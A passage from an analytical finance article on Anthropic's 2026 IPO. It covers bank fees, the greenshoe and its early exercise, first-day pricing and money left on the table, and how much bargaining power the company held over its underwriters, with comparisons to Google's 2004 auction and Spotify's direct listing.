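Anthropic would have paid the same total, though, at 59 basis points on every share. The banks may have preferred to take no fee on the greenshoe because that kept the published rate at 68 basis points. Chen and Ritter observe that banks justify their fees by pointing to recent deals, and a higher published rate helps them do that. There is no direct evidence that this was their reason.

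A greenshoe that pays no commission may even make banks slightly more willing to support a falling share price. If Anthropic had paid its usual commission and the shares had slipped to $82.80, a bank could have made 20 cents by buying a share in the market, which would have helped the price, or 56 cents by buying one from Anthropic through the greenshoe. Without the commission, the greenshoe share would earn the bank nothing, so the bank would do better buying in the market at any price below $83.

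### What else the banks gained

The fee was large even for the biggest banks. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had each earned more than $330 million from American IPOs in 2026 before Anthropic's, according to the Reuters figures in EconoTimes. Anthropic's IPO added $113 million for each lead bank, increasing its total by up to a third. Together, Anthropic and SpaceX paid $1.05 billion in fees. All the American IPOs in Ritter's data for 2024 raised about $20.5 billion. At that year's average rate, the fees would have been about $1.2 billion.

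Banks also wanted the deal because it would raise their place in the league tables. 凤凰网 reports that many banks accept low fee rates on large IPOs to rank above their competitors, and the complaints from SpaceX's co-managers suggest that ranking matters to them. It mattered more than usual in 2026. Companies worldwide had raised more than $357 billion through IPOs by late November, and Anthropic and SpaceX accounted for between 36% and 44% of the year's total, depending on whether the $357 billion already included Anthropic. A bank without a senior role on either deal had little chance of ranking near the top.

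A good ranking can help a bank win other clients, but it does not guarantee more work from Anthropic. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money, because its purchase and lease commitments are several times what the IPO brought in. Its current banks have an advantage because they already know the business, but Asker and Ljungqvist showed that companies often change lead banks between share offerings.

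Banks also make some money trading the new shares. Chen and Ritter cite a study of 312 Nasdaq IPOs from 1996 and 1997, in which the lead bank was usually the most active dealer in the stock for the first 60 days. Its trading profit was modest compared with its underwriting fee.

The banks' wider relationships with investors may be worth more than the Anthropic fee. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan earned $51.9 billion from their equities businesses in the first nine months of 2026, largely by trading shares and serving hedge funds. That averages about $17 billion per bank, so an increase of less than 1% would match the fee. Banks can please these clients by helping them get shares in a popular IPO. Anthropic's buyers did especially well. Ritter estimated that the first-day rise in the share price meant the company had forgone roughly $20 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set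 an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). American rules forbid banks from demanding inflated trading commissions in return for IPO shares, but a grateful client can still choose to do more business with a bank.

Anthropic's employees are another source of business for the banks. Fortune estimated that the IPO would make the average employee worth more than $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. Together, those 400 people would have at least $40 billion. If banks eventually managed a quarter of it for a yearly fee of 0.5%, they would earn $50 million a year, although employees would first have to sell Anthropic shares to free up most of the money. Several of the underwriters, including Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and UBS, have large wealth management businesses. No report shows how many employees have become their clients, and employees are free to choose a firm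 that didn't work on the IPO.

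## The offer price, the first-day rise and the early use of the greenshoe

Anthropic bargained hard over its banks' fee, but far more money depended on the offer price. Each extra dollar per share would have brought Anthropic and its co-founders another $1.1 billion from the public offering. An extra eight cents per share would have brought in more than the commission the banks gave up on the greenshoe.

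### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened the next day at $111.50. They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $88.91 on 20 November. They were flat on Monday 23 November, although most big technology stocks recovered that day, as Dina noted.

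On 24 November the shares closed below the offer price for the first time, according to the German news service IT-Times' *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026). They recovered quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which draws on CNBC, reports that they rose about 16% on 30 November alone.

The latest price is from the morning of 4 December, when the shares reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. AI stocks fell sharply that day, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

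| Date | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| Week of 23 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, highest trade | $124.17 | +50% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

Some of the December rise may reflect Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares, and traders often buy ahead of them.

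### Who got shares at $83

Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of stock, about six times the $81 billion Anthropic was selling. But investors pad their orders, as *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) warned. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a quarter of its order will ask for $400 million. If every investor had done this, real demand would have been about $125 billion, or about one and a half times the offering.

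Bloomberg reported that more than half of the institutions that bid received no shares, so Anthropic and its lead banks didn't cut every order by the same proportion. They may have favoured investors they expected to hold the stock for years, but there is no public list of allocations to confirm this.

Leaving so many institutions out of the IPO probably helped push up the price of the first trades, because funds that still wanted Anthropic shares had to buy them on Nasdaq. A fund that bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13% by the close, while one that received shares in the IPO had gained 17%.

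### How Fortune reached $20 billion

"Money left on the table" is economists' term for the difference between the offer price and the first day's closing price, multiplied by the number of shares sold. It is an estimate of how much more the sellers might have raised. Anthropic's shares rose $14.17 on the first day, and the total depends on which shares are counted.

| Shares counted | Number (millions) | Money left on the table |
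|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980.0 | $13.9 billion |
| Base offering and greenshoe | 1,127.0 | $16.0 billion |
| Base offering, greenshoe and private placement | 1,440.3 | $20.4 billion |

Ritter's estimate of roughly $20 billion, which Tully reported in Fortune, uses the widest of these measures. However, Tully's figure of $14.337 billion for the base offering would be right only if the shares had closed at $97.63. The error has little effect on the total, but it makes Anthropic look almost level with SpaceX, which left $14.417 billion on the table by the same measure. The real gap was about $530 million.

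Fortune called the amount Anthropic left on the table a record, but it is a record only if the private placement is counted. Counting the greenshoe but not the placement, SpaceX left about $16.6 billion on the table and Anthropic $16.0 billion.

The placement should arguably be left out of the first-day gain, because its shares are worth less than ones an investor can sell immediately. They carry no votes until the buyers sell them, and buyers of unregistered stock normally have to wait months before selling. The seven technology companies that bought the shares also paid $83 each and had a paper gain of $4.4 billion at the first day's close, including about $1.7 billion each for Google and Nvidia. Leaving the placement out gives $16.0 billion, which is a better figure for the gains of investors in the public offering. Individuals received less than a fifth of that stock, so their part of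 the gain was at most $3.2 billion.

By the widest measure, Anthropic gave up about $20.1 billion, and the co-founders gave up about $335 million on the shares they sold. The cost to the company was less than 2% of its market value. It ultimately falls on earlier shareholders, because Anthropic could have raised the same money by issuing fewer new shares.

The estimate also depends heavily on the day chosen. At the second day's close, the 1,440 million shares were worth $8.5 billion more than their buyers had paid. On 24 November they were worth less than the buyers had paid, and by 30 November they were worth $33.8 billion more. Anthropic also might not have been able to sell all of them at $97.17, because that price came from trading in only some of the shares.

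Tully suggests that Anthropic might have captured more of the money with a "Dutch auction". In such an auction, investors state how many shares they want and what they would pay, and the company sells to the highest bidders at a single price, set so that all the shares sell. Google used a version of this for its 2004 IPO, and its shares still rose 18% on the first day, slightly more than Anthropic's.

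### Why Anthropic accepted $83

Anthropic had enough influence to persuade 22 banks to take very low fees and accept unusual restrictions, so it is puzzling that it sold its stock for $14 a share less than investors were paying a day later.

Anthropic's 17% first-day rise was ordinary. By Ritter's count, American IPOs since 1980 have risen by an average of about 19% on their first day. The dollar amount was enormous because the offering was so large.

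In *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002), Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter tried to explain why companies accept this. They found that American companies going public between 1990 and 1998 left about $27 billion on the table, roughly twice what they paid their banks in fees. Most of it came from a minority of companies that, like Anthropic, raised their price during the offering.

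Loughran and Ritter's explanation uses prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome by comparing it with what they expected. When shares jump on the first day, a founder learns that the company sold stock too cheaply, but also that the founder's remaining shares are worth far more than expected, and the good news outweighs the bad. When the web browser company Netscape went public in 1995, it sold its shares for $151 million less than they were worth at the end of the first day, but its co-founder Jim Clark ended that day with a stake worth $544 million.

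The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic. A shareholder with 100 million shares who expected $74 a share, the middle of the price range, was $2.3 billion richer than expected at the first day's close. With roughly 13 billion shares outstanding, their portion of the $20.4 billion left on the table was only about $157 million.

The theory also fits Anthropic's close attention to fees. Loughran and Ritter argue that issuers object less to a low offer price than to a fee that costs them the same amount, because the fee is a visible expense. Anthropic bargained its fee down to $550 million, but the money it left on the table in the public offering was 29 times that amount.

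However, the explanation depends on what Anthropic's founders expected, and they may have expected more than $74. While the company was preparing to file, the Financial Times reported plans for a $2 trillion IPO, according to Private Banker International. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth far less, so founders who had hoped for $2 trillion would have had less reason to feel lucky on the first day.

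Anthropic also had practical reasons to avoid a high price. It will probably need to sell more stock to pay for its computing commitments, and investors who lose money on the first sale are less likely to buy in a second. Ritter also told Tully that employees and other investors held many Anthropic shares with no lock-up, so they could sell on the first day. He thought this might steady early trading by making more shares available, but it also increased the risk that sellers would outnumber buyers.

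A low offer price also gives some legal protection. Damages under Section 11 generally depend on how far a share has fallen below the offer price. An investor who paid $83 for a share now worth $97 has no loss to claim, even if the prospectus contains an error. The banks have the same interest in a low price, and they also benefit when clients who receive cheap shares send them more business.

Facebook's IPO in May 2012 showed the danger of asking for too much. Shortly before the sale, the company raised both its price range and the number of shares on offer, then set the price at $38. The shares closed their first day only 23 cents higher, after heavy buying by the banks, and by September they had lost more than half their value.

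Anthropic also set its price in a falling market. On 19 November the S&P 500 fell for a fifth day in a row, and investors saw a 94% chance of an interest rate rise in December (The Straits Times, 2026, *Wall Street ends sharply lower*). The main American indexes reached seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). On 20 November the S&P 500 and the Dow joined the Nasdaq in a "correction", a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*).

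The weak market is the most convincing explanation for why Anthropic didn't set a higher price. Other AI stocks were falling, and the company had already priced its shares five dollars above the top of its range. If it had charged $97, everyone who bought in the IPO would have been losing money by the close of the second day.

It is easier to argue that Anthropic missed an opportunity by not pricing the shares at $88. The extra $5 a share would have raised another $7.2 billion, including the greenshoe and the placement, and the shares would still have closed above the offer price on each of the first two days. They would have fallen below $88 the following week, but they fell below the actual offer price that week too.

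### How banks stabilize a share price

Bankers use the term "stabilization" for their support of a newly listed share's price. Trading to prop up a price would often be illegal manipulation, but securities rules allow it within limits after an offering if the prospectus tells investors it may happen.

The prospectus allowed Anthropic's banks to cover their short position of 147 million shares either by taking the shares from Anthropic or by buying them in the market (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support*, 2026). The table compares the two methods, assuming the share price falls and the banks can buy at an average of $78.

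| | Buy from Anthropic at $83 | Buy in the market at $78 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' cost | $12.2 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Banks' trading profit | None | $735 million |
| Extra money for Anthropic | $12.2 billion, before expenses | None |
| New shares issued | 147 million | None |
| Effect on the share price | No added demand | Buying that may slow the fall |

The banks can also combine the two methods. For example, they might buy 47 million shares in the market at $81 and then, if the price recovered, take the other 100 million from Anthropic. They would make $94 million, and Anthropic would receive $8.3 billion.

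Market purchases can give the share price only limited support. Once the banks have bought back all 147 million shares, they have covered their short position, and any further buying puts their own money at risk. Facebook's banks kept the shares above $38 on the first day but could not stop them from falling on the second.

### The dispute over the early exercise

Morgan Stanley, which handled stabilization for the syndicate, exercised the whole option after one day of trading. Anthropic announced this on 20 November, about four weeks before the option expired. The shares fell as low as $85 that day.

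Carsten Hesse, head of index events at the bank Berenberg, called the decision "less positive for investors", who were losing a possible source of buying support. EconoTimes noted that the banks could still buy Anthropic shares but no longer needed 147 million to cover the greenshoe. They could have had another reason to buy if they had sold more shares than the option covered, which is called a naked short. There is no report that they did.

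Dina quoted Craig Coben, a former head of equity capital markets at Bank of America, calling the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic". The timing partly supports his criticism. Anthropic secured $12.2 billion while its shares were well above the offer price, in a market that had been falling for days. Within three trading days of the announcement, the shares closed below $83, at the point when the banks' buying would have been most useful.

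The usual reply is that banks often exercise early when a new stock trades above its offer price. SpaceX's banks had also exercised their option in full by the time its offering closed, on the second day of trading. When Morgan Stanley decided to exercise, Anthropic's shares were 17% above the offer price, and the banks would have lost about $2.1 billion by covering their short position in the market. Exercising early also gave them the shares they had already sold to investors, which they might otherwise have had to borrow.

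This shows that the decision was normal, but it doesn't explain why the banks needed to make it so soon. They could have waited up to 30 days and still paid $83. If the price stayed high, they would have exercised the option later. If it fell below $83, they could have bought shares for less in the market, which would also have supported the price. If, for example, they saw a one-in-five chance of covering the whole position at $78, waiting would have been worth an average of $147 million to them, before the cost of borrowing any shares.

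Without a commission, the banks could profit from the extra shares only by buying in the market below $83, so they had a reason to keep the option open. That makes the early exercise harder to explain.

The banks may have exercised the greenshoe early because Anthropic wanted the money, although no source reports that it asked them to. They may also have wanted to avoid making hundreds of millions of dollars from a fall in their client's shares. Facebook's underwriters reportedly made about $100 million this way in 2012, when many of their customers were losing money. A profit of $735 million would have been larger than the whole fee on Anthropic's IPO and much harder to explain to the client.

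Hesse's concern proved justified for investors who sold in the last week of November. Those who sold at the low of $73.85 lost $9.15 a share, and the banks might have reduced that loss by buying shares in the market. Investors who held until 4 December were well in profit without that support.

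## Whether power has moved from banks to AI companies

Wang and Vinn attribute the bankers' complaints to a "new power dynamic". In their account, investors want AI shares so badly that AI companies can run their IPOs their own way, and banks have little choice but to go along.

Bargaining power here means the ability to get terms that the other side would normally refuse. A low fee alone doesn't prove it. The percentage fees on the SpaceX and Anthropic deals were the two lowest Ritter had ever seen, but he told Tully this was mainly because the deals were so large. The table applies this definition to Anthropic's main terms.

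| Term | Would banks normally refuse it? | Did Anthropic get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 0.68% | Not on an offering this large | Yes |
| No fee on the greenshoe | Yes | Yes |
| No lock-up on many existing shares | Usually | Yes |
| Tracked documents | Probably not | Yes, with most banks |
| Four bankers per team | Probably | Only formally, because banks worked around it |
| Six-month ban on working with rivals | Yes | Partly, because at least one banker refused |

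Anthropic obtained two terms that banks normally resist, a free greenshoe and the absence of lock-ups. SpaceX had won a free greenshoe five months earlier. The two restrictions that most annoyed the bankers are weaker evidence of power, because Anthropic did not fully get either.

### The argument and its weak points

Strong demand for shares gives a company power over its banks only if that demand makes the banks' selling skill less valuable, the company can replace any bank that objects, and the banks have too much to lose by walking away. The company can then set the terms.

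Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, and Wang and Vinn call the marketing "an easy sell". But some of those orders were inflated. Twelve days before pricing, Reuters reported that potential investors doubted whether the roadshow could go ahead in time for a November listing. The shares then closed below the offer price on their fourth day of trading. When demand can change this quickly, a company needs less help finding buyers but more advice on the price and on which investors will keep their shares.

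The banks also accepted some of the terms before they knew how strong demand would be. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley joined by June, five months before investors placed orders. Anthropic seems to have won the free greenshoe only after its public filing in late October, when the banks had a better idea of what investors wanted.

Anthropic could easily have replaced one of its smaller banks. Each of the 17 smallest underwriters took an average of about 21 million shares, worth $1.7 billion. If one had quit, the other 21 banks could have covered its shares by taking about a million more each. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would have been harder to replace. Each took ten times as many shares as a typical small bank, and a new lead bank would have had to repeat much of their due diligence. Investors would also have wondered why a lead bank had left.

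Anthropic needed a broad syndicate to raise so much money, so it could not have replaced all its banks at once and would have had to drop any demand that most of them refused. This limited the exclusivity it could ask for. Uber raised far less in 2019, yet its lead banks stayed out of Lyft's IPO, a kind of exclusivity that Anthropic did not get.

The claim that every large bank needed to be part of the deal is more convincing as a point about rankings than about earnings. The fee was small compared with what the largest banks earn from their equities businesses, but a bank that missed the deal would have lost its place in the year's league tables.

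However, a bank that tolerates an irritating client in return for $113 million and a top ranking has made a good deal. Its investor clients also gained from the low offer price. The banks may have disliked Anthropic's terms but still been glad to accept them, which suggests both sides had something valuable to offer.

The banks also gave Anthropic less than it asked for. They found a way around the four-banker limit, and there is no report that Anthropic punished any bank for this or for refusing to sign the six-month ban. Anthropic may not have known about the workaround or may not have cared.

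### Ritter's forecast

Ritter agrees that SpaceX and Anthropic had "some market power", but he does not expect other companies to gain much from it. He told Wang and Vinn that the big banks would probably carry on with "business as usual for all but maybe OpenAI".

His own data support this. Among American IPOs that raised more than $150 million between 2001 and 2024, 46.8% paid a fee of exactly 7%, according to *IPO Statistics*. In 1997 and 1998, 33.5% of large IPOs paid that rate. The 7% fee therefore became more common among large IPOs even as Facebook and Uber negotiated theirs down to about 1%.

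Few companies are large enough to ask for such concessions. Only 174 of the 2,734 IPOs in Ritter's data for those years raised $1 billion or more.

Dakin Campbell of The Information expected more imitation. He wrote before SpaceX's listing that Musk had probably made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to test similar limits. He compared this to Musk's trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla, which was followed by enormous packages for many other executives. Anthropic followed SpaceX on the greenshoe, but not in the loud publicity Campbell was writing about. He and Ritter could both be right if the very largest companies learn from each other and smaller ones can't do the same.

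### Google's auction in 2004

Google changed more about how its IPO worked in 2004 than Anthropic did in 2026, which suggests that AI isn't the source of a technology company's power to dictate to banks.

Google wanted its users to be able to buy shares and wanted to avoid selling them too cheaply. Anyone who registered with one of the 28 underwriters could bid, not just investors the banks already knew. Google paid the banks 2.8% of the proceeds, or $46.7 million. Earlier in 2004, Assurant had paid 4.75% on a $2 billion share sale, according to the Taipei Times (2004). At that rate, Google would have paid about $79 million.

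Hughes explains in *2004*, a look back at Google's IPO for the finance magazine IFR, that Google and its banks chose the price themselves instead of letting the bids alone determine it, as in a pure auction. They then filled the same fraction of every successful order. For example, if successful bidders wanted 23.5 million shares and Google was selling 19.6 million, each bidder would get about 83% of its order.

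Google first suggested a price of $108 to $135. It had to cut the range to $85 to $95, and its early investors and insiders roughly halved the number of shares they were selling. Google and the other sellers sold 19.6 million shares at $85, raising $1.67 billion. The shares closed 18% higher on the first day, so the sellers received about $300 million less than they would have at the closing price. That was roughly nine times what Google had saved on fees compared with paying Assurant's rate.

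Part of the problem was that Google gave the banks little reason to try hard. It paid no selling concession, the part of the fee that rewards brokers for placing shares with their clients. Koh reported in *Much ado about Google* that some underwriters were believed to have quietly advised individual clients to wait and buy later, when their brokers could earn a commission. Some institutions also stayed out because they disliked the process. Koh concluded that underpaying bankers is even worse for a company than overpaying them.

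Sam Hayes, a professor at Harvard, told the Taipei Times that auctions would "gradually supplant the traditional IPO", though this might take years. John Coffee, a professor at Columbia, also predicted more auctions. Michael Madden, a former head of investment banking at Lehman Brothers, thought they would work only for "marquee names".

Madden was closer to the truth, but most famous companies did not copy Google's auction either. *IPO Statistics* lists 12 auctions among the 960 American IPOs from 2005 to 2013 and no true auctions in the following decade. Facebook and Uber both used ordinary order books.

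In 2020 and 2021, five companies including Airbnb and DoorDash brought back one part of Google's method by requiring investors to give a price with every order. Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley ran each of the five deals, so the banks had adopted the idea without giving up their role. The requirement also did not stop companies from selling their shares too cheaply. Airbnb's rose 113% on their first day of trading.

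### Spotify and the direct listings

The music streaming company Spotify went further in April 2018 by going public without underwriters. It used a direct listing, in which a company sells no new shares and existing shareholders sell theirs on the exchange from the first day. As the law firm White & Case (2020) explains, this removes the underwriting fee and the usual lock-up, and the market sets the price.

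Before Spotify's direct listing, its chief executive, Daniel Ek, wrote that "Normally, companies don't pursue a direct listing", as quoted in World Finance's *Major tech companies are ditching IPOs in favour of direct listings*. The New York Stock Exchange published a reference price of $132, only as a guide. The shares opened at $165.90 and closed at $149.01, according to Fortune (2020). Spotify had not sold any shares at $132, so it lost no money when they opened higher.

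Spotify still needed banks for advice, and so did the office messaging company Slack, which listed the same way in June 2019. Slack reportedly paid its advisers $22 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Listings, an Alternative to Stock-based Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)* (2020).

More large companies copied the direct listing than had copied Google's auction. At least nine more companies had used one by late 2021, including Palantir, Roblox and Coinbase. A University of Florida analysis of eight direct listings found that the shares had gained 64.4%, compared with 26.8% for the S&P 500, according to CFO Dive. Ritter thought the stronger gains reflected how select the companies were. They could manage without underwriters because investors already knew them and wanted their shares.

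They also didn't need to raise money when they listed. Many had done so privately about three months earlier, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). Its largest example was Roblox, which raised $520 million. Anthropic's base offering raised 156 times as much. In late 2020 the SEC approved a type of direct listing in which a company can sell new shares, but no underwriters commit to buying them.

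The leading AI companies therefore depend on banks in a way that Spotify did not. Their fame gives them bargaining power, but their need for cash reduces it. Some companies also had this power before the AI boom, since Google was able to change the normal IPO process and Spotify was able to avoid it.

Anthropic sought a newer kind of control over its banks. Google and Spotify took work away from theirs, while Anthropic left its banks most of their usual work but tried to decide which bankers did it and whom those bankers could work for afterwards. Bankers and lawyers told Wang and Vinn that exclusivity this broad was rare, particularly for individuals. Other companies may have asked for it before, since such agreements are normally private.

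### What would happen in a weak market

The technology sell-off of November 2026 was only a partial test of Anthropic's power. When the company set its price, investors had still ordered far more shares than it was selling, and the banks had already accepted its terms. A harder test would be an IPO in which investors ordered barely enough shares to cover the sale.

In that position, Anthropic would have needed its banks to call reluctant investors repeatedly, so it would have had good reason to want larger teams and to pay a commission on every share. The banks would also have wanted more money for the risk of being left with unsold stock. Visa paid a 2.8% fee in 2008, during the financial crisis, which shows how much that risk can cost a large company.

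Google also went public in a poor market, in a month when nineteen American companies withdrew or postponed their IPOs. It accepted a much lower price but kept its auction and its low fee. A famous company may therefore have to lower its price before it has to change its process. But Google had to sell less than $2 billion of stock, and keeping to its terms would have been much harder with $81 billion to sell.

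A company can also wait if market conditions are poor. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic in June as one of the few companies able to list "in any market at any time". That month, OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Sam Altman was also holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Waiting puts pressure on banks because they normally earn their underwriting fee only when a deal closes.

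But OpenAI can wait only as long as it has money, and its latest attempt to raise some privately has gone badly. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than expected, and by 1 December it had cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still had not completed the round. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), a short report that names no source. If they are right, OpenAI may need its banks' help more than Anthropic did.

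OpenAI will probably still ask for a free greenshoe. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have now agreed to one twice, and it would be awkward to tell OpenAI that it deserves worse terms than its closest rival. If its order book looks weak, though, OpenAI may decide that the banks are worth paying.

OpenAI has less reason to copy Anthropic's restrictions on bankers. It has been more relaxed about secrecy, and two of its main rivals will already have gone public, so fewer of its bankers would be going straight to a competitor's IPO. Smaller AI companies may want such restrictions more, since they have secrets to protect too, but they will struggle to get them. A banker who refused to give up rival clients for Anthropic is unlikely to give them up for a company paying a small fraction of the fee.

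### Harm to bankers and harm to investors

Losing a chance to work for OpenAI, getting a junior title or earning nothing on the greenshoe hurts a bank, but not necessarily the people who buy the shares. Investors have more reason to worry about the four-banker limit and the late projections, because these could leave the banks with too few people or too little time to check the prospectus.

Banks have also sometimes used their freedom badly. At Credit Suisse First Boston, one of Google's two lead banks, a senior banker had acknowledged in court that he recommended giving IPO shares to some of the bank's clients. Patrick Byrne, who took the retailer Overstock.com public by auction in 2002, told the Taipei Times that ordinary banks gave shares to "their buddies". Koh criticized how Google treated its banks but still thought other companies should get more involved in their own IPOs. An issuer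 that watches its banks closely may prevent some abuses.

A bank that fears losing its place may keep its objections to itself, which puts investors at risk. Ritter told Campbell that lawyers and bankers have done much to keep companies in check over the years. Renée Jones, a law professor at Boston College and former SEC official, said that companies and their advisers are generally "very cautious" about what they disclose during an IPO.

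SpaceX is the better example of this check failing. In its prospectus, the company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest "in human history". Ritter could not think of another IPO with "such grandiose statements", yet 23 banks were named on the prospectus. The banks may have objected in private and lost, or decided the claim was too vague to get them sued.

Anthropic's lack of lock-ups may matter more to investors than anything the bankers complained about. In a 2023 case about Slack's direct listing, the Supreme Court ruled that investors suing under Section 11 must show that their shares were sold under the registration statement they say was misleading. This is very hard in a direct listing, because registered and unregistered shares trade together from the first day and buyers can't tell them apart.

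Anthropic's IPO may have created the same problem, because employees and earlier investors could sell many of their shares on the first day. Investors who received stock at $83 in the offering can easily prove where it came from, but anyone who bought on Nasdaq that morning may have got an employee's old shares, and might be unable to sue under Section 11 even if the prospectus proved wrong. The banks would then face fewer possible lawsuits, and so have slightly less reason to check the prospectus carefully.
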